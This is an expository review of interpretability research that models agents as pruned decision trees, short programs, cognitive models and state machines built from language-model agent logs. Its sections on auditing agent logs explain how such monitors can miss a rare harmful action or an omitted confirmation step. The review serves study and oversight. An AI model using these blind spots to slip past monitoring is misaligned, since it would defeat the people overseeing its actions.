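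Rarely used nodes are risky to remove, because a node may be rare and still decide whether the pole falls. VIPER deals with this problem through its weights. Adaptive pruning instead runs the pruned tree and measures its return, which is the total reward per run. It keeps the edit only if the return is at least

R_min = min(max(R_prev − Δ, Φ), Γ)

R_prev is the return before the edit, Δ is the largest drop allowed in one edit, and Φ is a floor for the whole process. Γ, the original return minus Δ, stops the required return from rising when pruning improves the tree. Suppose the original tree has a return of 500, Δ is 25 and Φ is 400. A tree with a return of 450 may fall to 425 in the next edit, but one with a return of 410 may fall only to 400. If an edit fails the test, the program splits the batch of removed nodes in half and tries removing each half separately, to find which nodes must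 be kept.

Ringer and Tokic call this a non-inferiority test, but it is weaker than the statistical test of that name because it compares averages without allowing for chance variation between runs. The paper's appendix also gives a different version of the rule, which takes the lower of R_prev − Δ and Φ. Under that version, the tree in the last example could fall to 385, below the intended floor.

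Adaptive pruning did best in most of the tasks. In cart-pole, its last edit reduced the tree from eight leaves to six with no loss of return. For most tasks, the return changed little at first and then dropped sharply once the tree became too small. The results for a simulated moon landing with continuous controls were less regular:

| Leaves | Average return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
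| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 | 149.8 |
| 116 | 137.9 | 164.4 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |
| 29 | 185.3 | 130.5 |

The tree with 32 leaves did better than the one with 126 and kept 87% of the original tree's return with 3% of its leaves. Part of this recovery may be luck, since returns vary so much from run to run. Ringer and Tokic suggest that pruning can also help by removing branches that fit chance patterns in the training data.

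A tree of this size can't imitate some policies well. Before pruning, the half-cheetah tree had a return of 5,023, compared with 8,898 for its network. For a simulated walking robot, the returns were 1,815 and 3,917. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) identifies this as a general weakness of imitation: a tree that can't approximate the expert well will perform poorly, even though a different tree of the same size might do the task better.

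Ringer and Tokic measure return and don't report how often the pruned trees agree with the networks. In another version of the moon landing, the unpruned tree had a return of 233, compared with 149 for its network. The tree scores higher, so it must behave differently from the network in ways that matter, and it could mislead someone who wants to know when the network will crash. Ringer and Tokic also did not test the trees on people. They use the number of leaves as a stand-in for comprehensibility, and acknowledge that a larger tree with familiar features may be easier to understand than a smaller one without them.

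## Agents modelled as short programs

A program can describe an agent that relies on memory, whereas a decision tree that reads only the current state cannot. Suppose a robot patrols a corridor from wall to wall. Its position halfway along doesn't show which way it will go, because that depends on which wall it reached last. A program can store the last wall in a variable. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents ROTE ("Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables"), which describes an agent with short Python programs inferred from a trace.

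The method assumes that much everyday behaviour follows scripts. A driver who doesn't know where a pedestrian is going can still predict that the pedestrian will wait for the green light and then cross.

### Weighing two programs on a five-step trace

ROTE gives a language model the trace and asks for a concise program that would produce the same actions. In the experiments it collects 30 candidates, which it weighs with Bayes' rule:

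p(λ | h) ∝ p(λ) × ∏ p(aᵢ | oᵢ, λ)

Here λ is a program, h is the trace, and aᵢ is the agent's action at step i after observing oᵢ. The prior p(λ) is the program's probability before ROTE compares it with the trace. Each program outputs one action per step, but a real agent may deviate from any program, so ROTE assumes a noise rate ε. It gives the program's action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the other actions.

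A robot on a grid has six actions: stay, right, left, down, up and interact. It goes right three times, reaches a wall, and goes left twice. Program A is "always go right". Program B is "go right until you reach a wall, then left until you reach a wall, and repeat". If A takes 10 bits to write down and B takes 18, and the prior halves with every bit, A starts out 2⁸ = 256 times as probable as B. With ε = 0.1, each program gives the action it predicts a probability of 0.9 and each of the other five 0.1 / 5 = 0.02, so each step that only B predicts correctly multiplies the odds in B's favour by 0.9 / 0.02 = 45.

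| Step | Robot's action | A predicts | B predicts | Odds of B to A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 1 : 256 | 0.4% |
| 1 to 3 | right | right | right | 1 : 256 | 0.4% |
| 4 | left | right | left | 45 : 256 | 15% |
| 5 | left | right | left | 2,025 : 256 | 89% |

After the first left turn, the best explanation is still that the robot always goes right and has slipped once. A second left turn makes that implausible. To predict the sixth step, ROTE averages the programs' predictions, weighted by each program's probability, and gets 80% for left, 12% for right and 2% for each of the other actions.

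As the trace grows, ROTE updates these weights and replaces programs that predict badly, a technique known as sequential Monte Carlo. A program stays if it predicts even one of 20 actions correctly. Replacement improved accuracy when there were few candidates but made little difference when there were many.

### The cost of a program and the cost of its errors

Taking the negative logarithm turns Bayes' rule into a sum of two costs, measured in bits:

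total cost = −log₂ p(λ) − Σ log₂ p(aᵢ | oᵢ, λ)

A program's description length is the sum of two terms. The first is the program's length under a code that gives likelier programs shorter encodings. The second is the extra information needed to reconstruct the trace of the agent's behaviour from the program's predictions. The best model is the program with the shortest description length.

In the example, an action takes 0.15 bits to encode if the program predicts it correctly and 5.64 bits if it doesn't. The total is 10 + 3 × 0.15 + 2 × 5.64 = 21.7 bits for program A and 18 + 5 × 0.15 = 18.8 bits for program B. The 3-bit difference corresponds to the final odds of about 8 to 1.

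The formula favours a more detailed program only if it corrects enough errors to offset its extra length. Correcting one error saves about 5.5 bits, so B's 8 extra bits are justified only if they correct at least two errors. The saving depends on the noise rate. With ε = 0.3, correcting an error saves only 3.5 bits, and A would still be ahead after five steps.

Five steps are also very little evidence. A program that only lists the robot's actions needs log₂ 6 = 2.6 bits for each, or 13 bits in total, so it would beat both A and B. But the list grows with every step and doesn't predict the next action. If the robot keeps patrolling, B is shorter than the list from the seventh step on.

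Jha and colleagues justify their preference for short programs with Solomonoff's theory of induction, which bounds a learner's total prediction error by the length of the shortest program that generates the data. ROTE's prior is instead the probability that the language model assigns to the code, one word fragment at a time. Longer code usually has a lower probability because each fragment multiplies the probability by a factor below 1, but a long passage of very common code may lower it only slightly. The language model also receives the trace before it generates the code, so the trace influences both the prior and the likelihood, and the result isn't strictly a Bayesian posterior.

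### Scripted agents, people and household robots

The first experiment used ten hand-written agents in a grid with walls and coloured blocks. Some patrolled, and others searched for the shortest route to a block and carried it somewhere. In the second, ten people acted out the same scripts from a description, without seeing the code. The third used Partnr, a household simulator in which agents built on language models do chores such as tidying up toys. Here the task was to predict which of 19 high-level tools the agent would use next, but not which object it would use the tool on.

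Jha and colleagues compared ROTE with three other approaches. Behaviour cloning trains a neural network to imitate the agent. Inverse planning assumes that the agent plans sensibly, and works out which goals and beliefs would explain its actions. Their version of it, AutoToM, uses a language model to suggest the goals and beliefs. The simplest approach asks a language model directly for the next action. The table gives the share of correct predictions, with the best of three small language models for each method:

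| Agents | Prediction | ROTE | Direct question | AutoToM | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | several steps ahead | 52% | 34% | 20% | 17% |
| People | several steps ahead | 33% | 18% | 16% | 17% |
| Household agents | next tool | 54% | 33% | 5% | 5% |

ROTE was also significantly more accurate than behaviour cloning in all three experiments, although the paper shows those accuracies only in graphs. The comparison with inverse planning is less informative, because AutoToM's accuracy was exactly zero with two of the three language models. That is well below a random guess, which suggests that it failed to produce usable answers. AutoToM might do better with a stronger language model.

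No short program generated the behaviour in the last two rows, and ROTE's results there are mixed. ROTE predicted people's behaviour about twice as well as random guessing, but was still wrong two times out of three. For the household agents, Jha and colleagues also tested a stricter version that requires every program to use a fixed set of internal states and transitions. With the language model that worked best overall, accuracy fell from 54% to 44%. With another model, it rose from 44% to 51%, but the margins of error were large. Jha and colleagues suggest that inverse planning may suit such goal-directed agents better.

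In a separate study, 25 people watched the first 20 steps of a trace and predicted the next five. ROTE's accuracy did not differ significantly from theirs, which Jha and colleagues describe as human-level performance. A study this small could miss a real difference, and the averages obscure differences between types of script. ROTE was better at predicting repetitive scripts, such as moving in an L-shape, while people were better at predicting goal-directed ones, such as taking all the pink blocks to a corner. The people had also seen three earlier traces from the same agent, but ROTE had not.

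ROTE's speed advantage comes mainly after the first prediction. It starts slowly because the language model has to write 30 programs, but it can then run them for as many steps as needed. AutoToM and asking the language model directly both require it to generate new text at every step. In the paper's graph, ROTE's computing time grows orders of magnitude more slowly with the number of predictions than that of the other two methods. After ROTE watched an agent for 20 steps on one map, its programs also predicted the agent's next ten actions on another map more accurately than the other methods did, though less accurately than on the original map.

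Thirty weighted programs are hardly easier to read than one large program, but ROTE was about as accurate in the grid when it used only the most probable one. None of the studies asked people to read the programs, and the two printed examples are not encouraging. The program for a scripted agent moves at random when there is no block to interact with, although none of the ten scripts does that. The program for a household agent chooses the tool "Explore" whenever it is available, so its code for picking up and placing objects runs only when "Explore" is unavailable.

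### Programs for human and animal choices

Psychologists have long written small programs by hand to describe how people and animals learn from rewards. In a typical experiment, the subject chooses repeatedly between options whose rewards change over time. A standard model stores a value for each option and updates it after each reward:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

With a learning rate α of 0.3, an option's estimated value rises from 50 points to 59 after it yields 80. The model then gives higher-valued options a higher probability of being chosen next.

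*Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (Castro, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025) automated the search for such models. It adapted FunSearch, a method from *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2024) in which a language model proposes programs and a separate evaluator scores them. The language model receives some earlier programs with their scores and writes a modified version. An optimiser then fits the new program's parameters, such as α, to each subject's choices, and the program's score depends on how well it predicts choices left out of the fitting. High-scoring programs become the starting points for further changes. In data from three species, the discovered programs predicted choices better than the best existing cognitive models.

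Earlier programs did not match neural networks. Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, closed most of that gap with a stronger search method, DataDIVER. They tested it on five datasets from people, rats, flies and monkeys, and measured fit as the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gave to the subjects' actual choices. On average, the best programs differed from recurrent neural networks, which keep a memory of past steps, by only 0.05 percentage points. The programs did better than the networks on three datasets and worse on one, in which people chose among four options.

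These programs were long and repetitive. Kasenberg and colleagues measured this with Halstead effort, an estimate of the work it takes a programmer to understand a piece of code:

effort = N log₂(η₁ + η₂) × (η₁ / 2) × (N₂ / η₂)

N is the total number of operators and operands, N₂ is the number of operands, and η₁ and η₂ are the numbers of different operators and operands. The best-fitting programs required about 13 times the effort of the hand-written models. A second search therefore looked for the simplest programs that kept a fixed share of the improvement in fit over those models:

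| Share of the improvement kept | Halstead effort, relative to the best-fitting program | Researchers' own impression |
|---|---|---|
| at least 90% | 30% | often not fully understandable |
| at least 75% | 14% | understandable with moderate effort |
| at least 50% | 10% | easy to understand |

Programs in the last row were simpler than the hand-written models, with 59% of their Halstead effort, and most still fitted better. In this case researchers could have a model that was both more readable and more accurate than the hand-written one, but the best-fitting models were not easy to read. The impressions in the last column come from experts in the field, and other readers may find the programs harder to read.

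### Why DisCo has a Validator and a Cleaner

A search that rewards good predictions will also reward a program that reads the subject's actual choice and then gives that choice a probability of 99%. Such a program would score better than any model that predicts the choice without seeing it, but it would explain nothing. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) addresses this problem with DisCo, which adds two checks to an evolutionary search like that of Castro and colleagues.

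The Validator rejects programs that give different results for the same input or use the choice they are supposed to predict. It also changes the data from later trials and rejects any program whose earlier predictions change as a result. It bans negative list positions because position −1 in Python is the last entry, which a program could use to read the end of the experiment at the start.

The Cleaner removes parameters that don't carry separate information. Suppose a model multiplies the reward by a sensitivity b and a scale c, and uses neither anywhere else. The pairs (2, 3) and (1, 6) then give identical predictions, so we can't learn anything about the person from the fitted value of b. The Cleaner checks for parameters that are strongly correlated or hardly vary between people, and prompts the language model to simplify the program. It keeps the simpler version if it fits about as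 well.

DisCo ranks programs by the Bayesian information criterion, where lower is better:

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

k is the number of free parameters, n the number of choices and L the likelihood of those choices. Half of this is roughly a description length, in which each parameter costs ½ ln n. It doesn't include the length of the code, so a convoluted formula costs no more than a simple one with the same number of parameters.

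Kwon and colleagues tested DisCo on planning, learning and memory tasks, and in all three it found models with lower average BIC scores than the standard ones. In the planning task, the score fell from 255 for the better standard model to about 221. When they removed both checks, searches that started from the simpler standard model had an even lower average score, 158, though it varied enormously between runs. Despite the better score, some of the accepted programs were invalid. Almost 18% gave different results for the same input, and 2.5% used the choice they were meant to predict.

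### Comparing people with language models

Programs in a shared language can also show how two kinds of agent differ. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 411 people with four language models in rock-paper-scissors. Each game lasted 300 rounds against one of 15 simple programs with exploitable patterns. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did, mainly because they found the patterns sooner.

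The researchers searched for programs that balanced fit against Halstead effort, and chose the simplest one whose score was within 0.005 of the best. The best-fitting programs predicted people about as well as a recurrent neural network did, and predicted the three stronger language models better than the network.

All the chosen programs learn which moves work well and try to predict the opponent, but they represent the opponent differently. The program for people counts how often the opponent has played each move, which takes three numbers. The Gemini programs use a table of nine numbers to record how often the opponent has played each move after each possible previous move, and the GPT 5.1 program uses 27 numbers. If the opponent repeats rock, paper, scissors in that order, the three counts are equal and don't help predict the next move, but the table of nine predicts every move.

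The human program describes average behaviour, so some individual players may still have tracked sequences. Wang and colleagues think expert players probably do.

In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) fit a program to a single wrong answer to a puzzle from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. In these puzzles, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that links the grids in each pair and applies it to a new grid. The method starts from a program for the correct rule. A language model proposes changes to a few lines, and the method keeps a changed program if its output matches the wrong answer, though up to two cells may differ in larger grids. In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the least common shape red. The most frequent wrong answer matches a program that colours the rightmost shape red, a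 rule that fits the first two example pairs but not the third.

Such programs reproduced 49% of the human errors and between 51% and 63% of the errors of two language models, one of which the researchers tested at three levels of reasoning effort. The programs for human errors were 19% shorter than the correct ones. This is partly because the method cannot add lines, but programs fitted to correct answers in the same way were only 5% shorter. Errors by language models showed a similar pattern, which was strongest when the model spent the least effort on reasoning. The remaining human errors may have no short program, or may come from rules more complicated than the correct one, which this method is likely to miss.

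### Does the code show how the agent works?

Two of ROTE's scripted agents show why predicting an agent's moves perfectly isn't enough to identify its program. One follows the outer wall clockwise, and the other plans the most efficient route from corner to corner while avoiding coloured blocks. They make the same moves as long as no block lies along the wall, so observation alone can't distinguish them. The description-length formula would favour the wall-following program because it is shorter, even if the agent was the planner. ROTE is a passive learner, so it can't put a block in the agent's path to test which program is right.

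LeGris and colleagues tested how often their method misidentifies the program behind an error, using cases where that program was known. They created 148 errors by editing programs and checked whether the method could find the edits. With up to three edits, it found a program that reproduced the wrong answer in 99% of cases, but it recovered the exact program in only 62% to 65%, depending on the number of edits allowed. Some of the alternative programs describe a different kind of mistake. For example, a rule that recolours only the background and a rule that omits the step of filling in the middle can both produce a square whose centre is the wrong colour. For real errors, the method found a median of two programs per answer and has no way to choose between them.

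In the learning task, the standard model explains differences between people by how strongly they react to good and bad outcomes. DisCo's best model has a single learning rate and explains the differences by how fast people forget the options they haven't chosen. Here too, a better fit alone doesn't establish that forgetting is the real cause. But the new model makes the testable prediction that, after the best option changes, people should take longer to switch to an option the longer they have ignored it.

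Kasenberg and colleagues ran tests of this kind. Two of their programs for human choices contained an unusual rule: the tendency to repeat an option drops to zero as soon as the person chooses something else. Beyond a certain point, these programs predict that the longer someone has stuck with an option, the less likely they are to return to it after a break. Standard models predict the opposite, but the researchers found the programs' predicted pattern in the data. This is stronger evidence for the rule than the programs' overall fit, but weaker than a new experiment would provide, because the programs came from the same dataset. The researchers still describe their programs as hypotheses. Wang and colleagues describe theirs the same way, and suggest looking for the same mechanisms inside the language models.

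Code has an advantage over prose explanations because running it produces the prediction. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to reason in words about how people choose between gambles and then predict the share who would pick each one. Its typical error was about 12 percentage points, compared with 11 for the best neural network. But a reader can't run the written reasoning to check that it leads to the predicted percentage. A reader can run a program to verify what the model does, though the agent may behave differently.

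That matters most in situations the trace doesn't cover. Suppose the trace never shows a robot carrying a block, but the program ROTE infers includes a rule that the robot immediately puts down any block it is carrying. The language model added that rule because such programs often contain one, and the trace contains no evidence for or against it.

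## State machines recovered from the logs of language-model agents

A company that runs a language-model agent usually logs every message, tool call and result from each task. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, August 2026) describes a method for turning large collections of these logs into a single finite-state machine. Like ROTE, the method only observes the agent, but it looks for what many runs have in common and builds the model by counting, without a language model.

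A finite-state machine is a set of states joined by arrows, each labelled with a symbol. The machine begins in a start state, and each symbol it reads moves it along the matching arrow. It is deterministic if no state has two outgoing arrows with the same symbol. Here the symbols are the agent's activities, such as "search" or "edit", and a state summarises the log so far, not the situation in the agent's environment.

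### Building a machine from three logs

The first step is to choose the vocabulary. Cho and colleagues write rules for each dataset that turn a message into an activity, for example by taking the name of the tool it calls. Suppose three logs of a coding agent then look like this:

```
Log 1: request, search, edit, test, submit
Log 2: request, search, edit, test, edit, test, submit
Log 3: request, search, edit, search, edit, test, edit, test, submit
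```

The algorithm arranges the logs in a tree in which logs share a branch for as long as they agree. This tree has 15 states and accepts only the three logs and their beginnings. The algorithm then merges all states that the agent reached through the same activity, so every "edit" in the tree becomes one state. This leaves six states, one for each of the five activities and one for the start. The arrows record which activity directly followed which:

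| From | To | Times observed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | request | 3 | yes |
| request | search | 3 | yes |
| search | edit | 4 | yes |
| edit | test | 5 | yes |
| edit | search | 1 | no |
| test | edit | 2 | yes |
| test | submit | 3 | yes |

Finally, the algorithm drops any arrow that it has observed only once, unless that arrow is the only way out of its state. The arrow from "edit" back to "search" therefore disappears, and the finished machine is

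```
start → request → search → edit ⇄ test → submit
```

This machine accepts logs with any number of rounds of editing and testing, although none of the three logs has more than two tests. It also accepts a log that stops after the first edit, because a log may end in any state. But it rejects log 3, which records a real run of the agent.

Dropping anything observed only once makes sense with thousands of logs, because most such observations are odd digressions, but it is risky for a safety check. If an agent deleted a customer's records in one run out of 2,000, the algorithm would probably remove the only arrow that leads to the deletion.

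Rare behaviour is also hard to capture without this filter. Cho and colleagues prove that if a machine has r arrows and each occurs in at least a share p of runs, then

N ≥ (1 / p) × ln(r / δ)

logs are enough to observe all of them with probability 1 − δ. For a coding agent with 51 arrows, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 693 logs. If the rarest arrow occurs in one run in 10,000, the formula requires about 69,000 logs, and the largest dataset in the paper has 8,337. The proof also counts an arrow as found after one observation, whereas the filter usually requires two.

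### What observed runs can't settle

The endless loop between "edit" and "test" is a guess. If the agent always gives up after ten rounds, every log will still fit the loop, so the mistake can't be detected from the logs. A learning algorithm could instead allow only as many rounds as have appeared in the logs so far. But if the agent can continue indefinitely, the algorithm has to revise its machine after each longer log and never arrives at the right one. Switching to a loop after 20 rounds doesn't solve the problem either, because another agent may stop at 30.

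Observed runs are positive examples, sequences that the agent can produce. Cho and colleagues cite E. Mark Gold's 1967 proof that positive examples alone, however many, are not in general enough to identify the source of the sequences. A negative example, a sequence that the agent can't produce, would rule out machines that are too permissive. In 1987, Dana Angluin published an active-learning algorithm that gets this information by questioning a teacher, who gives a counterexample whenever a proposed machine is wrong. A learner that has only logs has no such teacher, so Cho and colleagues claim only to recover which activities followed which in the observed runs, not the process that generated them.

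The most permissive machine has a single state, with an arrow for each activity leading back to that state. It accepts every log of the coding agent, but it also accepts any other sequence of the same activities, such as "submit, submit, request", so we learn nothing about the agent from it. EDSM, one of the established algorithms that Cho and colleagues tested, produced this machine. EDSM merges states when the evidence favours merging, but without negative examples it scores all merges equally and ends up merging every state into one.

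### Fitness and precision

Cho and colleagues define fitness as the share of a log's steps that the machine can follow, averaged over all logs. If the machine in the example skips steps it can't follow and carries on from the same state, it follows seven of the nine steps in log 3 and all the steps in the other two. Its fitness is then (1 + 1 + 7/9) / 3 ≈ 0.93.

Precision measures how well a machine rejects behaviour the agent would not produce. The one-state machine has a fitness of 1 and a precision of 0. By contrast, the tree before merging rejects almost every new log, including ordinary ones.

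Measuring precision requires sequences that the agent would not produce. Cho and colleagues made some by drawing activities at random and others by shuffling real logs. Their machines rejected all the random sequences and at least 99.9% of the shuffled ones. These tests are easy to pass, because a machine rejects any sequence with even one pair of neighbouring activities that it does not allow. A machine that allowed half of all possible pairs would still accept fewer than one in a million random sequences with 20 pairs.

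A harder test changes one step of a real log. The machines rejected 90% to 100% of logs with an extra step or with two neighbouring steps swapped, but were worse at detecting a missing step. In a set of telecom customer-service tasks, the machine accepted 39% of the logs from which the researchers had deleted one activity. A safety auditor might well be looking for this kind of omission, such as an agent changing a customer's contract without first asking for confirmation.

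### Twelve datasets

Cho and colleagues tested their method on twelve public datasets with nearly 32,000 logs in total, and compared it with nine other methods. Four of these learn state machines (RPNI, EDSM, Alergia and k-Tails), and one fits a hidden Markov model, whose states have no labels. Three come from process mining, which reconstructs business procedures from event records. The ninth, Agent Workflow Memory (AWM), collects common sequences of actions from successful runs.

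The machines have between 7 and 43 states and a fitness of at least 0.997 on logs held back from learning. The method always produces one state per activity plus a start state, so the machines' small size is not a finding about the agents. For SWE-agent, a coding agent, the researchers had grouped 175 commands into seven categories before learning. The high fitness is more informative, because it means that new runs contain almost no pairs of activities that were absent from earlier runs.

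The paper also reports that the machines are 15 to 3,036 times smaller than RPNI's. But RPNI needs negative examples, and on most datasets it reached its time limit before it finished merging. Alergia is a fairer comparison because it is designed for positive examples. It matched the machines' fitness with one to six times as many states.

Nine datasets record whether each run succeeded in a form that the researchers could use to predict failure:

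| Dataset | Logs | States | Next step correct with AWM | Next step correct with machine | Failure prediction (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (coding) | 2,000 | 25 | 67.7% | 70.5% | 0.80 |
| SWE-smith (coding) | 500 | 10 | 74.7% | 100.0% | 0.70 |
| WebArena (websites) | 8,337 | 25 | 65.5% | 81.2% | 0.90 |
| AgentNet (desktop) | 5,000 | 25 | not tested | not tested | 0.89 |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 2,166 | 27 | 55.0% | 70.7% | 0.77 |
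| tau2-bench airline | 800 | 18 | 56.5% | 57.3% | 0.86 |
| tau2-bench retail | 1,824 | 19 | 52.9% | 65.1% | 0.78 |
| tau2-bench telecom | 1,824 | 43 | 28.5% | 45.6% | 0.94 |
| ATBench (safety) | 1,000 | 15 | 47.8% | 62.5% | 0.89 |

### Predicting the next step

To turn the machine into a forecast, Cho and colleagues count how often each activity a followed each state q and add one to every count, so that nothing has a probability of zero:

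P(a | q) = (C(q, a) + 1) / (total count for q + number of activities)

In the hand-built machine, "test" led to "submit" three times and to "edit" twice. Adding one to the count for each of the five activities gives "submit" a probability of (3 + 1) / (5 + 5) = 0.4, "edit" 0.3, and each of the other three 0.1. The surprise of a step is −log₂ of its probability, so submitting after a test has a surprise of 1.3 bits, and searching after a test has 3.3 bits.

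The surprise averaged 0.93 bits per step over five datasets, compared with 2.44 bits for a forecast that ignores the current state. This is equivalent to narrowing the choice from about five equally likely activities to about two. The state machines' forecasts are practically identical to those from a simple table of which activity follows which. This is expected because the current state records only the last activity. For the same reason, a machine of this kind can't represent an agent that gives up after its third failed test.

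The state machine predicts the next activity from the last one alone, which makes it less accurate. Its most likely next activity was correct in 66% of steps for SWE-agent and 62% for tau2-bench telecom. A small recurrent neural network, which can use up to 50 earlier steps, was more faithful but not readable. It was correct in 85% and 81% of steps, respectively, on test sets of the same size.

The accuracy figures in the table come from a different test, in which a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, predicted the next step with help from either AWM or the machine. Its predictions were more accurate with the machine on all eight datasets, and six of the differences were statistically significant. On the retail tasks, the machine's advantage depended on how it was presented. The language model was right 27.6% of the time without help, 52.9% with AWM and 52.2% with a description of the whole machine.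 Accuracy rose to 65.1% only when the researchers left out the overall structure and supplied the probabilities for the current state and the 15 most common continuations. They chose this format using the retail tasks, so the retail row may slightly overstate the machine's benefit.

The 100% for SWE-smith is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The researchers report the same score without a language model, over 5,500 steps. But they also find that knowing the last activity in this dataset leaves 0.63 bits of uncertainty about the next one, which would be close to zero if the machine could always predict the next step. The recurrent network, which had much more information, reached only 86%.

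### Predicting failure

AUROC is the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and fitness alone did no better, because the machine can fit failed runs as well as successful ones. For example, an agent that keeps editing and testing without ever submitting makes only transitions that the machine allows.

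The much higher values in the table come from a classifier with 200 small decision trees. Its inputs include how often a run visits each state, how surprising its steps are, how long its messages are and how often errors occur in each state. The machine defines the states, but much of the information in these inputs comes from outside it. On SWE-agent, a simpler classifier reached an AUROC of 0.813 with features grouped by state and 0.793 with features of the activity sequence that don't use the machine. This small gain may not be due to the machine, because only the features grouped by state included message lengths and errors.

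Some of the signals are easy to understand. Failed SWE-agent runs looped about twice as often as successful ones (55 times on average, compared with 25), and reaching "submit" was the strongest sign of success. On WebArena, however, successful runs looped more.

Holistic AI, an AI governance company, provided the computing resources, and four of the seven researchers list it as an affiliation. The paper declares no competing interests. A company in this field could still benefit from evidence that such monitoring works, so an independent replication would be useful.

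### One machine for four chat models

The tau2-bench logs record GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet doing the same customer-service tasks. Cho and colleagues built one state machine from all four sets of logs, and it had a fitness of 1.000 on each set. They take this as evidence that the tools, tasks and prompts shape an agent's behaviour more than the language model does.

The result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the pooled machine includes every arrow that any of the four models used more than once and is therefore bound to fit all of them well. A machine built from the pooled logs of a coding agent and an airline agent would also fit both almost perfectly, although the two agents have little in common.

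A better test is to build a machine from one model's logs and run it on another's. The average fitness was then 0.962 for the airline tasks, 0.972 for retail and 0.990 for telecom, so most of the steps that one model takes also occur in another model's logs. Part of this overlap is unavoidable, because in any model's logs a tool's result follows a call to that tool, and the customer speaks after the agent sends them a message.

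Fitness also doesn't measure how often a model uses each arrow. Suppose one model tests its code after 99% of edits and another after 1%, and both otherwise submit it untested. Both use the same two arrows, so each would have a fitness of 1 on the other's machine, but their users would have very different experiences. Cho and colleagues found signs of such differences. When they trained a failure predictor on one model and applied it to another, the average AUROC fell from 0.877 to 0.786, and in the airline tasks from 0.926 to 0.773.

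The four models share most of their transitions, but the perfect score comes from a permissive machine. The machines also failed to detect a missing step most often on these datasets. To find out whether the surrounding system affects behaviour more than the model does, researchers would have to run the same model with different tools and prompts and compare the changes in its behaviour with the differences between models.

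### Letting a language model choose the vocabulary

Cho and colleagues write the rules for naming activities by hand. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, August 2026) uses a language model for this instead. Its logs come from an agent that types commands into a computer and reads the output, so two runs that do the same thing may contain quite different text.

The language model does the abstraction in three stages. It first reads all the runs and proposes categories for actions and outputs. An output category combines how useful the output was with what it was about, for example "discovery" and "file". The model then merges categories that mean the same thing. Finally, it rereads each run and gives every step one action category and one output category from the merged list.

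Alergia then learns a Markov chain, which is a state machine with a probability on each arrow. Like Cho and colleagues' method, it starts with a tree of all the logs, but it merges two states only if what follows them is statistically similar. A state can therefore reflect more than the agent's last step. For example, the first edit in a run and an edit after a failed test can remain separate states if the agent behaves differently after them.

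The extra memory requires more data. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues recorded 20 runs per task, each with at most 20 steps, and one of the chains has 57 states. Each state in that chain therefore has at most about seven steps on average, so many of the probabilities are rough estimates. Cho and colleagues found that Alergia's larger machines predicted failure less well than their own on most datasets, and they attribute this to the small number of observations per state.

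A chain with 57 states is hard to take in, so Lopez-Miguel and colleagues shortened it. In one task, they kept only the shortest paths to success and removed the loops, which left seven states. In another, they kept the most likely transitions, removed states that can't lead to success, and merged each group of states that the agent can circle between. This reduced 41 states to seven, but one of the merged groups hid a step that mattered for success. Both methods also remove the dead ends, which a reader would need to understand how the agent fails.

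The chains do contain usable information. A much smaller language model succeeded in 23 of 60 runs when Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used the chains to give it one hint at a time, compared with 1 of 60 without hints. The hints suggested specific commands, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the chain's structure. Summaries of the whole strategy helped less. Similarly, GPT-4.1-mini did better with the current state's probabilities than with the whole machine.

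It is still unknown whether the chains help people. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues plan user studies to find out, and Cho and colleagues did not test their machines on people. The *ATLAS* paper doesn't compare the language model's categories with human judgements. If the language model gives two different actions the same label, the chain will merge them, and the diagram won't show the mistake.

### What simplification removed from game-playing machines

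Earlier work extracted state machines from an agent's internals. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, studied recurrent neural networks that play Atari games and store their memory as a long list of numbers. They trained two more networks to compress the memory and the screen into short codes in which every entry is −1, 0 or 1. They then inserted both networks into the original one, ran it, and recorded which code followed which. Each memory code became a state with an action attached.

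For Pong, this gave machines with about 380 states. A standard algorithm then merged logically equivalent states, leaving three or four with no loss of score. In the three-state version, the current screen alone determines the next action, so Koul and colleagues concluded that the network did not use its memory meaningfully. In Bowling, by contrast, the machine plays a fixed sequence of actions regardless of what is on the screen.

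The conversion was less successful in two other games. In Breakout, the score fell from 773 to 423 at best. After clearing the first board, the player has to press a button to continue, and the converted network never pressed it. This situation is so rare that it hardly affected the training of the compressed codes, but failing to press the button ended the game.

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found that merging states had also removed what a person needs to understand the machine. Merging preserves the actions but not the meaning of the states, so a single state in the small Pong machine covers game situations that look completely different to a person. The researchers returned to the large machines and simplified only the diagram. They replaced each stretch of states without a choice with a single arrow,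 leaving only the decision points, where the next state depends on the screen.

In Pong, one decision point remained, at which the network chose between three loops once per round. The network was reacting to a very slight difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. A saliency map for this choice highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles, which could be mistaken for sensible play. When Danesh and colleagues forced the machine to take the same loop every time, it still scored the maximum of 21.

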